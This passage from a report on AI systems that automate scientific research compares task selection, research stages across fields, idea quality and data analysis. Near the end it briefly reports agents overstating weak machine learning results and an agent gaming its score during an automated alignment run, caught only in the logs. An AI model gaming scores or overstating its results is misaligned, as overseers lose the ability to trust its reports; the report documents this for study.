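The machine learning results involve this kind of selection. Weng and colleagues chose their tasks partly because people could supervise the work. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks, and accepted each benchmark only after extensive checks. Both choices were sensible for a first test, and Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to score. The selection matters more when other people use the results to judge how easily AI could do machine learning research in general.

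Drawing problems from the literature would make a fairer sample because AI systems' developers would have less control over the choice of problem. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a way to turn published papers into tasks for these systems. Its builders reproduce a paper's result, define what would count as progress, and score each system by how much it improves on the human method. But a paper can become a task only if its experiment runs on a computer and someone can define a score, so the sample still leaves out much of science.

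### The same steps in different fields

*AutoResearch AI* also rates systems on five stages of research. The table counts how many of the survey's example systems cover each stage fully.

| Stage | Computational research (8 systems) | Chemistry and materials (9) | Biology (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Hypotheses and plans | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Experiments | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Checking and feedback | 5 | 4 | 2 |
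| Writing up | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the chemistry and biology systems in the survey cover experiments, and the biggest difference between fields is in writing up the results. But the survey chose these examples because they automate something, and many of their builders never intended to produce a paper. The ratings also don't measure the range of experiments a system can do, so a robot that repeats one procedure can get the same rating as a program that writes new experiments.

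Language models have similar trouble with ideas in every field. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a blind study of language-processing research in which the models' ideas seemed more novel than experts' but less feasible. A follow-up study found that the gap grew once people carried the ideas out. In the natural sciences, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for hypotheses, and they tended to suggest similar ones.

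Machine learning can compensate by testing more ideas, and those tests can also teach a model to propose better ones. *Scientist World* trained a small model to suggest ideas, which a stronger model carried out, and rewarded the small model only when its ideas worked in real experiments. On the median new task, the results matched those of the leading systems. This training would be slower in biology, where the experiment behind each reward might take days.

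Fields differ most in how easily AI can carry out experiments. An agent doing machine learning research can write a new experiment and run it at once, although DeepScientist's coding errors show that this often fails. A mathematical proof needs no experiment. A laboratory robot can run only the procedures that people have prepared for it.

Analysing results differs less between fields, because the data are digital by that stage. An agent can run the same statistical test on error rates or cell counts, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes with either. Kosmos was much better at analysing biological data than at interpreting it, and Trehan and Chopra's agents overstated weak machine learning results. Trehan and Chopra therefore recommend checking the raw logs instead of the agents' summaries.

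Judging which problems matter and which results to trust remains difficult even in machine learning. In *TASTE*, most models did little better than chance at choosing the better of two safety proposals. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an agent that spent part of a run gaming its score. A researcher who knew the task well didn't notice, and the team found the cheating only when they analysed the logs.

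Biologists may also have to wait much longer to find out whether a result is any good. Robin's suggestion of ripasudil, for example, still needs clinical trials.
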